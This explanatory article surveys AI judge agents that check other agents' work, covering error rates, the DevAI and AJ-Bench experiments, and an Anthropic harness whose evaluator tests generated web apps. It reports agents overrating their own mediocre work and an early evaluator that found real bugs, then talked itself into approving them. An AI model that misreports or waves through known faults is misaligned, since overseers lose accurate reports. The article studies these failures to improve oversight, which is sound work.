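# Can one AI agent check another's work? Judge agents, their errors, and the problem of checking what a change will affect

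## What it means for one agent to check another

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses an action, such as running a command or querying a database, reads the result, and repeats this until it decides that the task is finished. Agents write software and move data between systems. Human review of this work is slow and expensive, so developers often have a second AI system decide whether the result is right. The agent that does the task is the *worker agent*. A *judge agent* is an agent that decides whether the worker's output is acceptable and can use tools to check it.

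A company might ask a worker agent to move 200 customer records from an old database table into a new one. The agent writes a script, runs it and reports that it moved 200 rows. If the connection dropped halfway and the script's retry copied three rows twice and skipped three others, the new table would still hold 200 rows, but three customers would be missing.

The worker's closing message doesn't show this. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide published by the AI company Anthropic in January 2026, distinguishes the transcript of a run from its outcome. The transcript, also called the *trajectory*, is the record of every step, tool call and result. The outcome is the final state of the environment in which the agent worked. If an agent says it has booked a flight, for example, the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. A check can cover the trajectory, the outcome,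 or both.

### Kinds of check

The easiest way to check an agent's work is to have the agent do it. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), a study of agents that write engineering simulations, uses the term self-verification for the checks an agent runs on its implementation before submitting it. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) followed ten agents through command-line tasks and found that they attempted some verification after 99.5% of complete candidate solutions. When a check reported an error, it was right about 93% of the time, but the agents then fixed the error in only 49% of cases on average. Many wrong solutions passed without any check reporting an error.

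Lenient tests that agents write for themselves only partly explain why work that passes its tests can still be wrong. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) examined 184 cases in which a coding agent's last test run passed, the agent claimed success, and the work still missed the requirement. In 93 of them, the agent had run the project's existing test suite. In the others, it had run its own script or a narrower selection of tests. Existing tests cover what earlier developers cared about, which may not include the new request.

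A model may also judge its own work too leniently. *Verification Mirage* (2026) found that, on questions about medical images, models accepted their own answers more readily than other models' answers, and that this preference was stronger when the answer was wrong. But *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) measured 20 models and found that only eight favoured their own output, while nine were biased against it and three had no measurable bias.

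Fixed checks are pieces of code with a set pass condition, such as a unit test or a database query. The obvious check for the migration counts the rows in the new table and passes if there are 200. Here it passes when it should fail. A better check compares customer numbers between the two tables and fails immediately. Both checks are fast, repeatable and take little compute, but they test only what their author thought of.

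Fixed checks can also reject good work. Anthropic reports that some tasks in Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line exercises, asked for a script without specifying where to save it, but the tests looked for it in one particular place. In a flight-booking exercise, the model Claude Opus 4.5 failed the test because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer. The problem remains when agents write the checks. *VerifierBench* (2026) examined checking programs that agents had written and tested on sample solutions. In eight of the 16 faulty programs it analysed, the agent had included an unjustified condition but tested only samples that met it, so every trial came out as intended and the agent left the condition in.

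A *text-only judge* is a language model that grades an output by reading it, a method often called LLM-as-a-judge. It can grade outputs that nobody could write a fixed test for, such as a summary or an explanation. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) writes this as ŷ = J(x, C), where the verdict ŷ depends only on the output x, the supplied context C, and what the model already knows. Given the migration script and its log, such a judge might spot the faulty retry, but it cannot open the new table.

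A judge agent can check another agent's work. The survey defines it as an evaluator that carries out explicit checks and bases its verdict on the results. At least one check must obtain evidence, verify a specific point, or reconsider a judgment in light of another check's result. The judge works in a loop. From its current state of knowledge sₜ, it picks an action aₜ, receives an observation oₜ, and updates its state to sₜ₊₁. When it stops, it derives the verdict from the final state. For the migration, the first action might be a query for customer numbers that are in the old table but not the new one. The query returns three numbers. A second query finds three duplicates, and the judge rejects the work.

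The definition excludes some systems that sound like judge agents. Calling a model an auditor does not make it a judge agent, and neither does asking it for the same overall score five times and taking a vote. The definition does not require tool use, so a model that reads another judge's reasons and revises its own assessment would also qualify. For the migration, though, only access to the database can settle the question.

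### When checking is easier than doing

Having a second agent check the work makes most sense when checking is easier than doing, as it often is. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) attributes the difference to search. Doing a task means finding a solution among a vast number of candidates, while checking means deciding whether one candidate is a solution. Anyone with a reliable checker could in principle solve the task by proposing candidates and testing each in turn, and the task is hard because that search takes so long. For example, writing a migration script that survives a dropped connection takes some skill, but checking whether any customers are missing afterward takes one query that compares two lists of customer numbers.

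The advantage shrinks when the requirement is vague. If the company had asked the worker to "tidy up the customer data", no query could settle whether it had succeeded, because reasonable people might disagree about, for example, whether to merge two customers who share an address. Anthropic's proposed test is that a task is well specified if two domain experts, working separately, would reach the same verdict on it. If they would not, a judge's verdict is an estimate of quality. Picking outputs by that estimate raises their average quality but doesn't guarantee that any one of them is correct.

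Checking also gets harder as the claim gets broader. To confirm that this run moved these 200 customers, a judge needs to check only one table. But a judge could run tests for a week without establishing that the script will work on every table the company may later give it, because that claim covers cases nobody has seen.

A judge may also not see the relevant evidence, or may see it and discount it. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) had four models check answers that cited internet standards, some of which had been replaced by newer ones. The judges always saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents, minus any sentence that stated the replacement. In some conditions they also saw a line from a record of which standard had replaced which. The researchers had deleted half the links from that record, so it listed some replaced standards as still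 in force.

On the 24 wrong answers whose link was missing from the record, every judge caught fewer errors with the record than without it. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 23 catches to one, GPT-5.5 from 23 to nine, Claude Opus 4.5 from 17 to nine, and Gemma 4 26B from 13 to none. A gap in an official-looking record was enough to make the judges pass wrong answers, even though they still had the texts containing the clues. A warning that the record was incomplete restored most of the lost catches for all but Gemma, but also led to some false alarms on correct answers. The test covers one kind of error in one collection of documents.

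### Two kinds of error

Measuring a judge's accuracy requires the *ground truth*, the correct verdict established independently of the judge, for example by hidden tests or human experts. The *false acceptance rate* is the share of wrong outputs that the judge approves, and the *false rejection rate* is the share of correct outputs that it rejects. A false rejection usually wastes time, because the worker redoes the job or a person steps in, while a false acceptance passes wrong work on as approved.

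How much wrong work gets through depends on the worker as well as the judge:

Pr(work is wrong and accepted) = Pr(worker is wrong) × Pr(judge accepts, given that the work is wrong)

Suppose the worker gets 20% of migrations wrong, and the judge accepts 30% of wrong work and 90% of correct work. The product is 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06, or six migrations in every hundred. The full count for a hundred migrations looks like this:

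| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work is correct | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Work is wrong | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Total | 78 | 22 | 100 |

The judge's accuracy is 86%, since it is right in 72 + 14 of the 100 cases. But the company uses only the 78 migrations that the judge accepted, and six of those (7.7%) are wrong. Without a judge, 20% would have been wrong. The judge helps a good deal, but it still accepts 30% of the bad migrations.

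Accuracy doesn't show this because it combines both kinds of error, and most of the work is correct. A more lenient judge that accepts 78 of the 80 correct migrations and 12 of the 20 wrong ones is also 86% accurate, but 12 of the 90 migrations it accepts, or 13.3%, are wrong. A judge that approves everything without looking is 80% accurate.

The share of accepted work that is wrong also depends on the worker, so a judge that is good enough for one worker may not be good enough for another. If the first judge, with the same error rates, checks a worker that is wrong half the time, it accepts 45 correct and 15 wrong migrations out of a hundred, so a quarter of what it approves is wrong.

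The judge's errors also distort scores when developers use it to measure how often a worker is right. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give an example with the same error rates. If θ is the true share of correct work, the judge approves a share of 0.9θ + 0.3(1 − θ), or 0.3 + 0.6θ. A worker that is right 80% of the time appears to be right 78% of the time, but one that is right 30% of the time appears to be right 48% of the time. Developers who know both error rates can correct the score by subtracting 0.3 from the approval rate and dividing by 0.6. Lee and colleagues estimate the error rates from a sample of outputs that people have labelled. This corrects the average score but doesn't identify the six bad migrations.

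### Precision, recall and F1

Studies of judges often report three other figures, which we can compute from the table above by treating correct work as the class the judge is trying to pick out. *Precision* is the share of accepted work that is correct, 72 out of 78, or 92.3%. *Recall* is the share of correct work that the judge accepts, 72 out of 80, or 90%. *F1* is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 91.1% here and is high only when both precision and recall are high.

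If "wrong work" is the target class instead, precision is 14 out of 22, recall is 14 out of 20, and F1 drops to 66.7%, even though the judge and its verdicts are the same. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) criticizes F1 because it depends on which class is the target and because it leaves out one cell of the table. When correct work is the target class, F1 leaves out the 14 bad migrations that the judge rightly stopped. The paper favors *balanced accuracy*, the average of the judge's success rates on the two classes, which here is (90% + 70%) / 2 = 80%.

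In one of their comparisons, two judges looked for rule violations in 1,000 responses, 83 of which contained one. The first caught 63 and raised 133 false alarms, while the second caught 47 and raised 69. The second judge scores higher on plain accuracy (90% to 85%) and F1, but the first scores higher on balanced accuracy (81% to 75%). Which judge to deploy depends on how harmful a missed violation is compared with a false alarm, which none of these scores measures.

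With that caution, F1 can help show whether tools make a judge better. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had the same models judge 516 results from 155 tasks, once by reading the trajectory only and once with access to the environment in its final state or to web search. With that access, GPT-5-mini's F1 rose from 59.0 to 72.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 64.5 to 77.3. Letting the judge take more steps raised scores further, but letting it reason longer did not reliably help. GPT-5-mini scored 72.4 at low reasoning effort, 76.0 at medium and 73.8 at high.

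The gains varied widely, from 31 and 25 points on PowerPoint tasks to 1.8 and 6.4 on tasks in the database system Postgres, the closest match to the migration. On a set in which half the work is correct, a judge that approves everything has a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 66.7. Shi and colleagues describe their database and file tasks as balanced between successes and failures. If the Postgres part is close to an even split, the text-only scores of 65.5 and 66.3 are about what that judge would get, and GPT-5-mini's score with tools, 67.3, is barely higher. Access to a database evidently does not ensure that a judge runs the right queries.

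Tools may add nothing when there is little to inspect outside the text. You et al. compared agentic judges with ordinary reasoning models on three benchmarks made of fixed pairs of responses, and found that the agentic judges were not consistently better. On JudgeBench, which tests whether a judge can pick the objectively correct answer, the best agentic system scored 66.7 and the best ordinary reasoning model scored 67.7.

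### Independence

*Independence* is the degree to which a checker uses different evidence from the worker and makes different errors. A worker that rereads its own script has little independence. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that a second pass in the same context keeps the same selection of evidence and many of the same blind spots, and recommends a separate reviewer that starts from the acceptance criteria and the finished product. This separates only the roles, and the reviewer may still share the worker's training biases or read the same misleading documentation. The 30% in the worked example therefore depends on the worker as well as the judge, and rises when the two tend to make the same mistakes.

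### What else the change will affect

A judge can be right that an agent's output is correct and still miss a problem the change causes elsewhere. Suppose the migration is flawless, with all 200 customers in the new table and no duplicates, but a billing program that nobody mentioned still reads the old table. Next month, that program sends invoices to outdated addresses.

*Change impact analysis* is finding out which other parts of a system a change will affect. The usual tool is a *dependency graph*, a map of which components call, import, read from or otherwise rely on which others. A *hidden coupling* is a real dependency, like the billing program's, that the map does not show.

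Tests can do part of this checking. A *regression* is a failure, caused by a change, of something that worked before. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming tasks, accepts a fix only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking those that already passed. Such tests matter because agents do cause regressions. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* documents one in which GPT-5.6, working on the Python library cleo, undid work that had already passed acceptance. But a test suite protects only the behaviour that somebody wrote a test for, usually within one codebase, so it may not cover the billing program if that belongs to another team.

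"Is this output right?" and "what else will it break?" are therefore different questions. To answer the first, a judge needs only the requirement and the result. There is no set limit on what it may need to know to answer the second, and a judge that uses a dependency graph with a missing link is in much the same position as the models that relied on an incomplete record of standards. The cases cover the two questions in that order, starting with experiments in which people had already established the right verdict.

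## The DevAI experiment: a judge agent measured against human graders

The method got its name from *Agent-as-a-Judge* (Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues, October 2024). The researchers had three AI systems build small machine-learning projects and asked human experts to grade the results. They then measured how often a judge agent and a text-only judge agreed with the experts.

### The tasks and the workers

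Researchers at Meta AI and the Saudi university KAUST wrote DevAI, a set of 55 tasks. Each task consists of a request, usually a paragraph long, and a list of requirements. There are 365 requirements in all. In one task, the request is for a program that recognises emotions in recorded speech. Its seven requirements include that a certain file loads a certain dataset and that the program saves its accuracy to a certain text file. Requirements can depend on one another. For example, the accuracy figure means little if the program never processed the recordings.

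Three popular open-source coding systems, MetaGPT, GPT-Pilot and OpenHands, attempted every task. All three ran on the model GPT-4o and had 30 minutes per task. According to the human graders, MetaGPT met 22% of the requirements, OpenHands 43% and GPT-Pilot 45%. If a requirement counts only when the requirements it depends on are also met, the figures fall to 7%, 29% and 29%. GPT-Pilot and OpenHands each completed one of the 55 tasks, and MetaGPT completed none.

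### How the judge reaches a verdict

The judge checks one requirement at a time. It starts by mapping the project's files and how they depend on one another. A language model uses this map and the requirement to pick up to five files that seem relevant, and the judge reads them. In one version of the experiment, the judge also searches the trajectory for steps that involved those files, such as one where the worker ran them and got an error message. The model then uses all this evidence to answer "satisfied" or "unsatisfied", with a short justification.

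None of these steps runs the worker's code. The judge can confirm that a results file exists and read it, but it can't rerun the program to check whether it produces the same file.

Zhuge and colleagues added the judge's parts one at a time and tested each version on OpenHands's work. With only the final question to the model, the judge agreed with the human verdict on 65% of requirements. Adding the map raised agreement to 76%, reading files raised it to 82%, and picking out the relevant files raised it to 90%. A search tool for code snippets cut agreement to 86%, and a planning step and a memory of earlier verdicts also lowered it slightly. The researchers suspect that memory made the judge too ready to approve a requirement after approving the previous one. The drop from search may not carry over to larger projects, since these had only hundreds of lines of code, which a model could usually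 read all at once.

### The human graders

Three of the paper's authors did the grading. They had few instructions, because the researchers wanted to capture how much ordinary graders differ. One grader required code to run and do its job. Another judged the code by reading it, without running anything. Two graders disagreed on roughly 10% to 30% of requirements, depending on the pair and the worker being graded. The three then debated their disagreements and reached a consensus, which served as the ground truth.

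The version of *Agent-as-a-Judge* published at the machine-learning conference ICML (Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports a check on that consensus, in which ten outside master's and doctoral students graded seven of OpenHands's results. Their majority vote matched the consensus on 95% of the 42 requirements. This agreement supports the consensus, although seven results is a small sample.

### Agreement with the consensus

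The table gives the percentage of requirements on which each judge or grader agreed with the consensus.

| | MetaGPT | GPT-Pilot | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only judge, no trajectory | 84.2 | 65.3 | 60.4 |
| Text-only judge, with trajectory | 68.9 | 71.9 | 70.8 |
| Judge agent, no trajectory | 88.5 | 83.9 | 90.4 |
| Judge agent, with trajectory | 92.1 | 86.6 | 90.2 |
| Average human grader | 89.3 | 84.9 | 85.7 |
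| Best human grader | 92.6 | 91.0 | 89.9 |
| Majority vote of the three | 95.1 | 94.0 | 94.3 |

The judge agent beat the text-only judge on all three workers. With the trajectory, it also did better than the average human grader on every worker, but the best grader still beat it on two of the three. Without the trajectory, it fell slightly below the average grader on MetaGPT and GPT-Pilot. The researchers had to write their own logging code to collect the trajectories, and they describe such data as nearly inaccessible in practice. The human scores are probably somewhat too high, though, because the graders helped write the consensus they were scored against.

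MetaGPT failed 78% of its requirements, so a judge that rejected everything would have agreed with the consensus 78% of the time. The text-only judge with the trajectory agreed only 69% of the time.

Both kinds of error can be worked out from the published figures, because false acceptances and false rejections add up to all the disagreements, and the difference between them is the gap between the judge's approval rate and the consensus's. On OpenHands's work, the text-only judge without the trajectory accepted about 7% of unmet requirements but rejected 83% of met ones. The judge agent, also without the trajectory, accepted 8% of unmet requirements and rejected 11% of met ones. Finding the right files therefore helped the judge recognise good work but not catch more bad work.

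When given the trajectory, the text-only judge approved 43.2% of OpenHands's requirements, close to the consensus figure of 42.9%. But it misjudged 29% of the requirements, accepting about 26% of the unmet ones and rejecting 34% of the met ones. These errors nearly cancelled out in the total, so comparing only the overall scores would have made the judge look much more accurate than it was.

Half of the judge agent's 36 listed errors concerned datasets or data processing. One requirement was that the worker tune two training settings. The judge saw that the code set them and approved, but the graders rejected the work because setting a value isn't tuning it. In another case, OpenHands made up a dataset instead of using a well-known collection of news articles. According to the paper, the file's path and contents fooled the judge into approving the work, but the paper's table of errors shows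 the judge rejecting it and the graders approving it.

### Time and money

The graders spent 86.5 hours, 58 on grading and 28.5 on reaching a consensus. At $15 an hour, the researchers estimated the cost at $1,297.50. The judge agent took just under two hours and cost $30.58 in model fees, about 98% less time and money. The text-only judge finished in 11 minutes but cost almost as much as the agent, $29.63, because its input wasn't filtered for relevance.

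An AI expert usually costs more than $15 an hour, so the true saving in money may be larger. But this compares the judge with three graders and their long debate. Compared with a single grader, who took about 19 hours, the judge saves about 90%.

### How far the result reaches

DevAI covers one kind of work, and its requirements are meant to be explicit and easy to check with a yes or no. It lists softer wishes, such as that a stylised image look appealing, separately as optional preferences. In ordinary use, somebody has to turn a vague request into a list of requirements before a judge can check them, and the experiment didn't test whether the judge could write that list.

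The worker agents are also out of date. They left mostly unfinished projects, so much of the judge's work was noticing missing parts, which is easier than finding a subtle fault in work that looks complete. The judge's model, GPT-4o, is just as old. Replacing it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised agreement with the human graders from 90% to 93%.

Even 90% agreement on single requirements leaves a lot of doubt about verdicts on whole tasks. A DevAI task has about 6.6 requirements on average. If the judge's errors were independent, it would get every verdict on a task right only about half the time (0.9^6.6 ≈ 0.5). When given the trajectory, the judge decided that GPT-Pilot had completed three tasks and OpenHands two. The human graders' consensus was one each, so at least three of the judge's five approvals were wrong.

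### Judges that can inspect the result

Shi and colleagues considered DevAI too small and narrow to show what judge agents can do in general. Their benchmark, AJ-Bench, has 61 web research tasks, 42 tasks with files or databases, and 52 with office software. For the file, database and office tasks, they replayed the worker's recorded actions in a fresh environment, then let the judge explore the final state. A judge of database work could therefore run its own queries, which the DevAI judge could not have done. Other researchers later reused AJ-Bench to test judges with false expert notes.

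Much of the rise in DeepSeek-V3.2's F1 with tools came from rejecting good work less often, as in DevAI. The table shows its error rates with and without tools.

| Type of task | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Files | 50% → 49% | 30% → 9% |
| Postgres databases | 70% → 57% | 11% → 6% |
| PowerPoint | 11% → 11% | 54% → 21% |
| Excel | 33% → 19% | 28% → 21% |
| Multi-step web research | 21% → 36% | 49% → 17% |

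With tools, DeepSeek still approved about half of the failed file tasks and more than half of the failed database tasks. If it checked the customer migrations from earlier with its Postgres error rates, and the worker again got 20% of them wrong, about 13% of the migrations it approved would be wrong. GPT-5-mini was stricter on databases. Tools cut its false acceptance rate there from 46% to 35%, but its false rejection rate rose from 26% to 29%.

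A stronger model can make up for a lack of tools. Gemini 3 Pro, reading only the trajectory, had an F1 of 75.1, ahead of GPT-5-mini with tools and not far behind DeepSeek with tools. Tools can also lower scores. In a smaller test of four more models, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on the file tasks fell from 69.8 to 62.7 when it could inspect the files. Some of these differences may be noise. The Word category, for example, has only 24 results.

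Most of DeepSeek's errors came after it had found the evidence. Shi and colleagues attribute 56% of its errors on file tasks to misreading what the tool returned, 37% to drawing the wrong conclusion from the right evidence, and only about 7% to a missing or wrong tool call. In one task, a worker had to move all files with duplicate content to a new folder, but it left one copy of each in the old folder. The judge found all seven duplicate pairs and considered the strict reading of the instruction, but approved the work because the worker's interpretation was "defensible". A person might have approved it too, since the instruction is somewhat ambiguous, but the benchmark's test required every copy to be moved.

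Another worker was supposed to fix a bug in a neural network but made an irrelevant change instead. The judge read the entire file, focused mostly on that change, and never checked the layer whose input size was wrong. More tools would have helped little in either case. Later verifier designs instead make the judge support its verdict with specific evidence.

In a third case, the judge correctly wrote that a required file didn't exist, but the system recorded a pass. The researchers suspect that the judge ran out of space before giving its final verdict, or that the software picked up the wrong part of its answer.

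### Judges that see the correct answer

Giving judges the correct answer might help if they often misread evidence. Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *AgentJudgeBench*, tested this at the software company ServiceNow with six text-only judges. The job was narrower than in the other two experiments. A worker receives a request and a list of 8 to 19 tools, then writes out which tools to call, in what order and with what inputs. The tools are never run, and the judge assesses only the plan.

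The benchmark has 3,808 such problems, all synthetic, and the correct plans take six shapes. Some are simple chains. In others, one result feeds several calls, several results feed one call, or the plan splits and rejoins. Of the last two shapes, one has optional steps and the other has something like a loop. Each request comes in an easy, a medium and a hard wording. The hard wording is vaguer, but the correct plan stays the same.

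A program compares each plan with the correct one and scores its choice of tools, inputs, order and coverage of the request, each from 0 to 1. The judge scores the same four criteria as 0, 0.5 or 1. If the program's score on a criterion is p and the judge's is ℓ, their agreement on it is 1 − |p − ℓ|, and the overall agreement is the average over the four.

When the judges did not have the correct plan, agreement fell steadily as the wording got harder. For GPT-5.4, it fell from 92% on easy requests to 80% on hard ones. The six judges, whatever their size, scored within five points of one another on each worker's hard plans.

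These numbers are less impressive when compared with a judge that gives full marks to everything. Its agreement would be 1 − |p − 1|, which equals p, so on average it would match the worker's own score. On hard requests, the plans of the worker Llama 3.3 70B scored 84.5%, and the six judges' average agreement was 84.3%. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 80.0% and 81.4%. The judges improved on this baseline most when GPT-5.4 was the worker, with average agreement of 79.5% against a worker score of 72.9%. A good part of the fall in agreement therefore seems to come from workers making more mistakes while the judges kept approving.

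Part of the problem came from the instructions, which told judges without the correct plan to start from full marks. When Verma and colleagues changed the starting point to half marks, agreement on hard requests rose by 4.1 and 5.6 points for the two weakest workers, but by at most one point for the other three.

Showing the judges the correct plan raised QwQ-32B's average agreement from 85.6% to 89.1%, but lowered GPT-5.4's by 1.5 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 3.9. Gemini's drop was largest on easy requests, at about 5.6 points, and was less than one point on hard ones.

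A judge that is given the correct plan may still check only the steps the worker included. In one example, a user asked for the growth rate of bacteria in cheese, a safe storage temperature and the shelf life at that temperature. The worker's plan left out the shelf life. Gemini, judging with the correct plan, gave the worker full marks for order because the two steps present were in a sensible sequence. Without the correct plan, it gave half marks, though for an unrelated reason.

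A judge can also rely on the answer it is shown instead of checking the work itself. A worker planned a cloud-budget forecast with two calls, the first of which needed a number that neither the user nor any earlier step had supplied. Gemini noticed this when it judged the plan without seeing an answer, but when it was shown one, it wrote that the two calls were independent and could run in any order.

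To test how much the answer's content mattered, the researchers replaced it with the correct plan for a different problem of the same shape. QwQ-32B scored almost exactly as it did with no answer, so it apparently detected that the plan was irrelevant. On medium requests, Gemini's agreement was 86.4% with either the right or the wrong plan, and 92.1% with no plan. It seems more likely that the presence of a reference changed how Gemini marked, while the content had little influence. Verma and colleagues conclude instead that Gemini anchors to whatever reference it receives. But if it had compared the worker's tools with those for an unrelated problem, it should have rejected nearly everything, and its agreement should have collapsed.

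Sometimes the judge is right and the reference answer is too narrow. One request required two independent calculations about a bank transaction and then a step that combined them. The worker did the two calculations in the opposite order from the reference, which makes no difference to the result. The program gave the worker 0.33 for order because only the last step was in the expected position. QwQ-32B gave full marks, and this counted as a disagreement.

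Human reviewers accepted 92.7% of the program's scores on a sample of 120 hard problems. They accepted only 82.5% of its scores for inputs, mainly because the program had penalised extra inputs that the tool allows. Each problem had a single reviewer, who saw the program's score before judging it, so the true rate of agreement may be lower.

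## Anthropic's app-building agents: an evaluator that found faults and approved anyway

The judges in DevAI and AJ-Bench graded finished work, and nothing further happened to it. In *Harness design for long-running application development* (2026), Prithvi Rajasekaran of Anthropic describes a system in which the worker has to fix whatever the judge rejects. A harness is the software around a model that assigns tasks, passes files between agents and decides when to stop.

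Anthropic wanted its model Claude to build whole web applications over several hours without human help. Applications from earlier attempts often looked impressive but had bugs that showed up when somebody used them. Having the agent assess its own work didn't solve this, because agents tended to praise what they had made even when it was plainly mediocre.

### Planner, generator and evaluator

The system has three agents. The planner turns a request of one to four sentences into a product specification. It leaves out most technical detail, because a wrong technical decision in the specification would affect everything built on it. The generator, or worker agent, builds the application one feature at a time, in stages called sprints. The evaluator, or judge agent, tests the result of each sprint.

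Before a sprint starts, the generator proposes what it will build and how to verify it. The evaluator reviews the proposal, and the two exchange files until they agree on a "sprint contract" that defines "done". Prabaker and Wilson (2026) add in a talk about the same system, *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*, that the evaluator objects to excessive scope, weak tests and missing edge cases. One contract, for a level editor, had 27 criteria. Unlike in DevAI, where people wrote the requirements, the agents write them here, so a requirement that both agents overlook may never get a test.

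The evaluator then operates the running application through Playwright, a tool for controlling a web browser. It clicks through the pages as a user would, and also tests the server's responses and the state of the database. It scores the sprint on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any score falls below its minimum, the sprint fails, however high the other scores are, and the generator receives a list of what went wrong. Because the evaluator assigns the scores, a lenient evaluator can still pass faulty work.

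### The game maker

Rajasekaran asked for a program for making retro video games, with a level editor, an image editor, and a mode for playing the games. Claude Opus 4.5 built it once alone, which took 20 minutes and cost $9, and once with the full system, which took six hours and cost $200.

The solo version looked plausible at first. Its editors opened, and characters appeared on screen in play mode, but they didn't respond to the keyboard. The code connecting the characters to the running game was broken, and nothing in the interface showed where. In the full system's version, Rajasekaran could move a character and play, but the character overlapped with a platform after landing on it, and a wall too high to jump blocked the way.

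This comparison doesn't show how much the evaluator contributed. The full system also had a planner, which expanded the request into 16 features over ten sprints, and the system ran 18 times as long. In an earlier experiment on page design, Rajasekaran noticed that putting the grading criteria in the generator's prompt improved the generator's first attempt, before the evaluator had given any feedback. A fairer test would give a single agent the same specification, criteria and budget, and run each setup several times.

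The bugs that the evaluator reported are better evidence of what it added. Rajasekaran lists three:

- A tool for filling a rectangle with tiles placed them only where the user started and stopped dragging. The code contained a function for filling the whole area, but releasing the mouse didn't trigger it properly.
- The delete key didn't remove a selected starting point for a character. The code required two variables to be set, and clicking on the starting point set only one.
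- A request to reorder the frames of an animation failed. The server's rule for addresses ending in a frame number came before its rule for the address ending in "reorder", so it tried to read that word as a number and returned an error.

Prabaker says the third bug had passed the unit tests. A text-only judge might also have missed the first bug, since the function it would look for was there. The evaluator named the faulty code in each case, so the generator could start fixing it without investigating.

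### Known faults and untested features

The evaluator did not work this well at first. In early runs, Rajasekaran watched it identify real problems, talk itself into deciding they weren't a big deal, and approve the work. Prabaker and Wilson also describe early versions that found bugs and deferred them instead of requiring a fix. Similarly, the AJ-Bench judge found every duplicate file and then called the worker's mistake "defensible." Anthropic's evaluator already had the evidence it needed to reject the work, so better browser tools would not have helped.

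The evaluator also tended to test only the obvious uses of a feature and skip the edge cases, so subtler bugs often got through. More testing would have helped catch those bugs, but the lenient approvals called for a stricter standard. Rajasekaran doesn't say how common each failure was, though a later experiment with false expert notes measures a similar split.

In *WebTestBench*, Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much an untuned tester misses. They had an AI service generate 100 web applications. Human testers wrote a checklist for each one and recorded which items failed. Agents then wrote their own checklists and tested the applications, using Playwright and the same Anthropic agent software as Rajasekaran's system. Claude Opus 4.5 found 16.5% of the known defects, and only a third of the defects it reported were real. GPT-5.1 found 33.3%, the most of the ten models. The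 models often passed an item just because they had seen no explicit sign of a fault.

When the researchers gave GPT-5.1 the human checklist, it found 63.4% of the defects. This supports settling the criteria before testing, although people wrote that checklist, whereas agents write the sprint contracts.

### Tuning the evaluator's prompt

Rajasekaran improved the evaluator by reading its logs, looking for verdicts that a human reviewer would have disagreed with, and rewriting its prompt to prevent them. The grading seemed reasonable only after several rounds. Prabaker recommends reading the whole log rather than a summary, which can leave out the observation that made a wrong action look sensible.

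This method uses one person's judgement as the ground truth. Rajasekaran doesn't report how many disagreements there were before and after the tuning, or any results from applications not used in it, so it is hard to tell how much the evaluator improved or whether the same prompt would work as well for another kind of product. The evaluator's scores also continued to differ from Rajasekaran's preferences. In the page-design experiment, scores generally rose from round to round, but Rajasekaran regularly preferred a middle version to the last.

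After tuning, the evaluator still missed small layout problems, awkward interactions, and bugs in deeply nested features that it hadn't tested thoroughly. Such features are hard to test because reaching them may take many steps. A judge can sometimes skip those steps. *WebGameBench* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) let an agent set a browser game to the moment just before a rare event, confirm that the game was in that state, and then perform the last step through the normal controls. In a game like Tetris, this revealed that reaching the target score didn't advance the player to the next level.

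They also compared the agent's verdicts with those of human players on 43 games. Agreement on whether a game was usable was 66.7% at medium reasoning effort, 82.1% at high effort and 85.0% at the highest setting. In AJ-Bench, by contrast, more reasoning did not reliably help. Planning may be more useful for playing a game than for inspecting a folder, but 43 games are too few to be sure.

### Why use a separate judge?

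Rajasekaran claims that developers can make a separate evaluator sceptical much more easily than they can make a generator critical of its own work. Once the evaluator produces specific complaints, the generator has something definite to fix. Rajasekaran doesn't claim that separating the two roles removes leniency, since the evaluator is still a language model and tends to judge language models' output generously.

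Prabaker compares this to noticing faults in a painting or a meal, which people can do without being able to make a better one. The team tried showing the evaluator the generator's trajectory but preferred a structured handover, because the generator's reasoning can pass its mistaken confidence on to the evaluator. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) provides some experimental support for keeping the roles apart, finding that models rate an identical output as more correct when it is presented as their own.

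Reviewing in a new session may not help much without the tuning, however. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted five errors in each of 30 pieces of work, including code and technical documents, and had Claude Opus 4.6 look for them. A reviewer in a new session, which saw only the finished piece, had an F1 of 28.6, compared with 27.1 for a single review in the session that had produced the work. The difference was not statistically significant, and both found fewer than 30% of the errors.

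The new session did clearly beat a second review in the original session, which scored 21.7 and raised more false alarms than the first review. A new session therefore seems the better choice for an additional review. The study is small, and Song discarded one run because its records could not be verified. The errors were also planted rather than made by the model, so the results don't show whether a worker is especially likely to miss its own mistakes.

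### When the evaluator is worth its cost

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 while Rajasekaran was trying to simplify the system. The new model could build for over two hours without losing track, so Rajasekaran removed the sprints and had the evaluator test the application only after a full build. The evaluator was now unnecessary on tasks that the generator could do reliably alone, but it still caught real faults in the parts of an application that were near the limit of the generator's abilities.

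The customer migration example shows why this would happen. In that example, the worker gets 20 of every 100 migrations wrong, and the judge stops 14 of those but also rejects eight good ones. If the worker got only two wrong, the same judge would stop 1.4 bad migrations on average and reject 9.8 good ones. Seven in eight of its rejections would then be mistakes, even though it judges both good and bad migrations as accurately as before.

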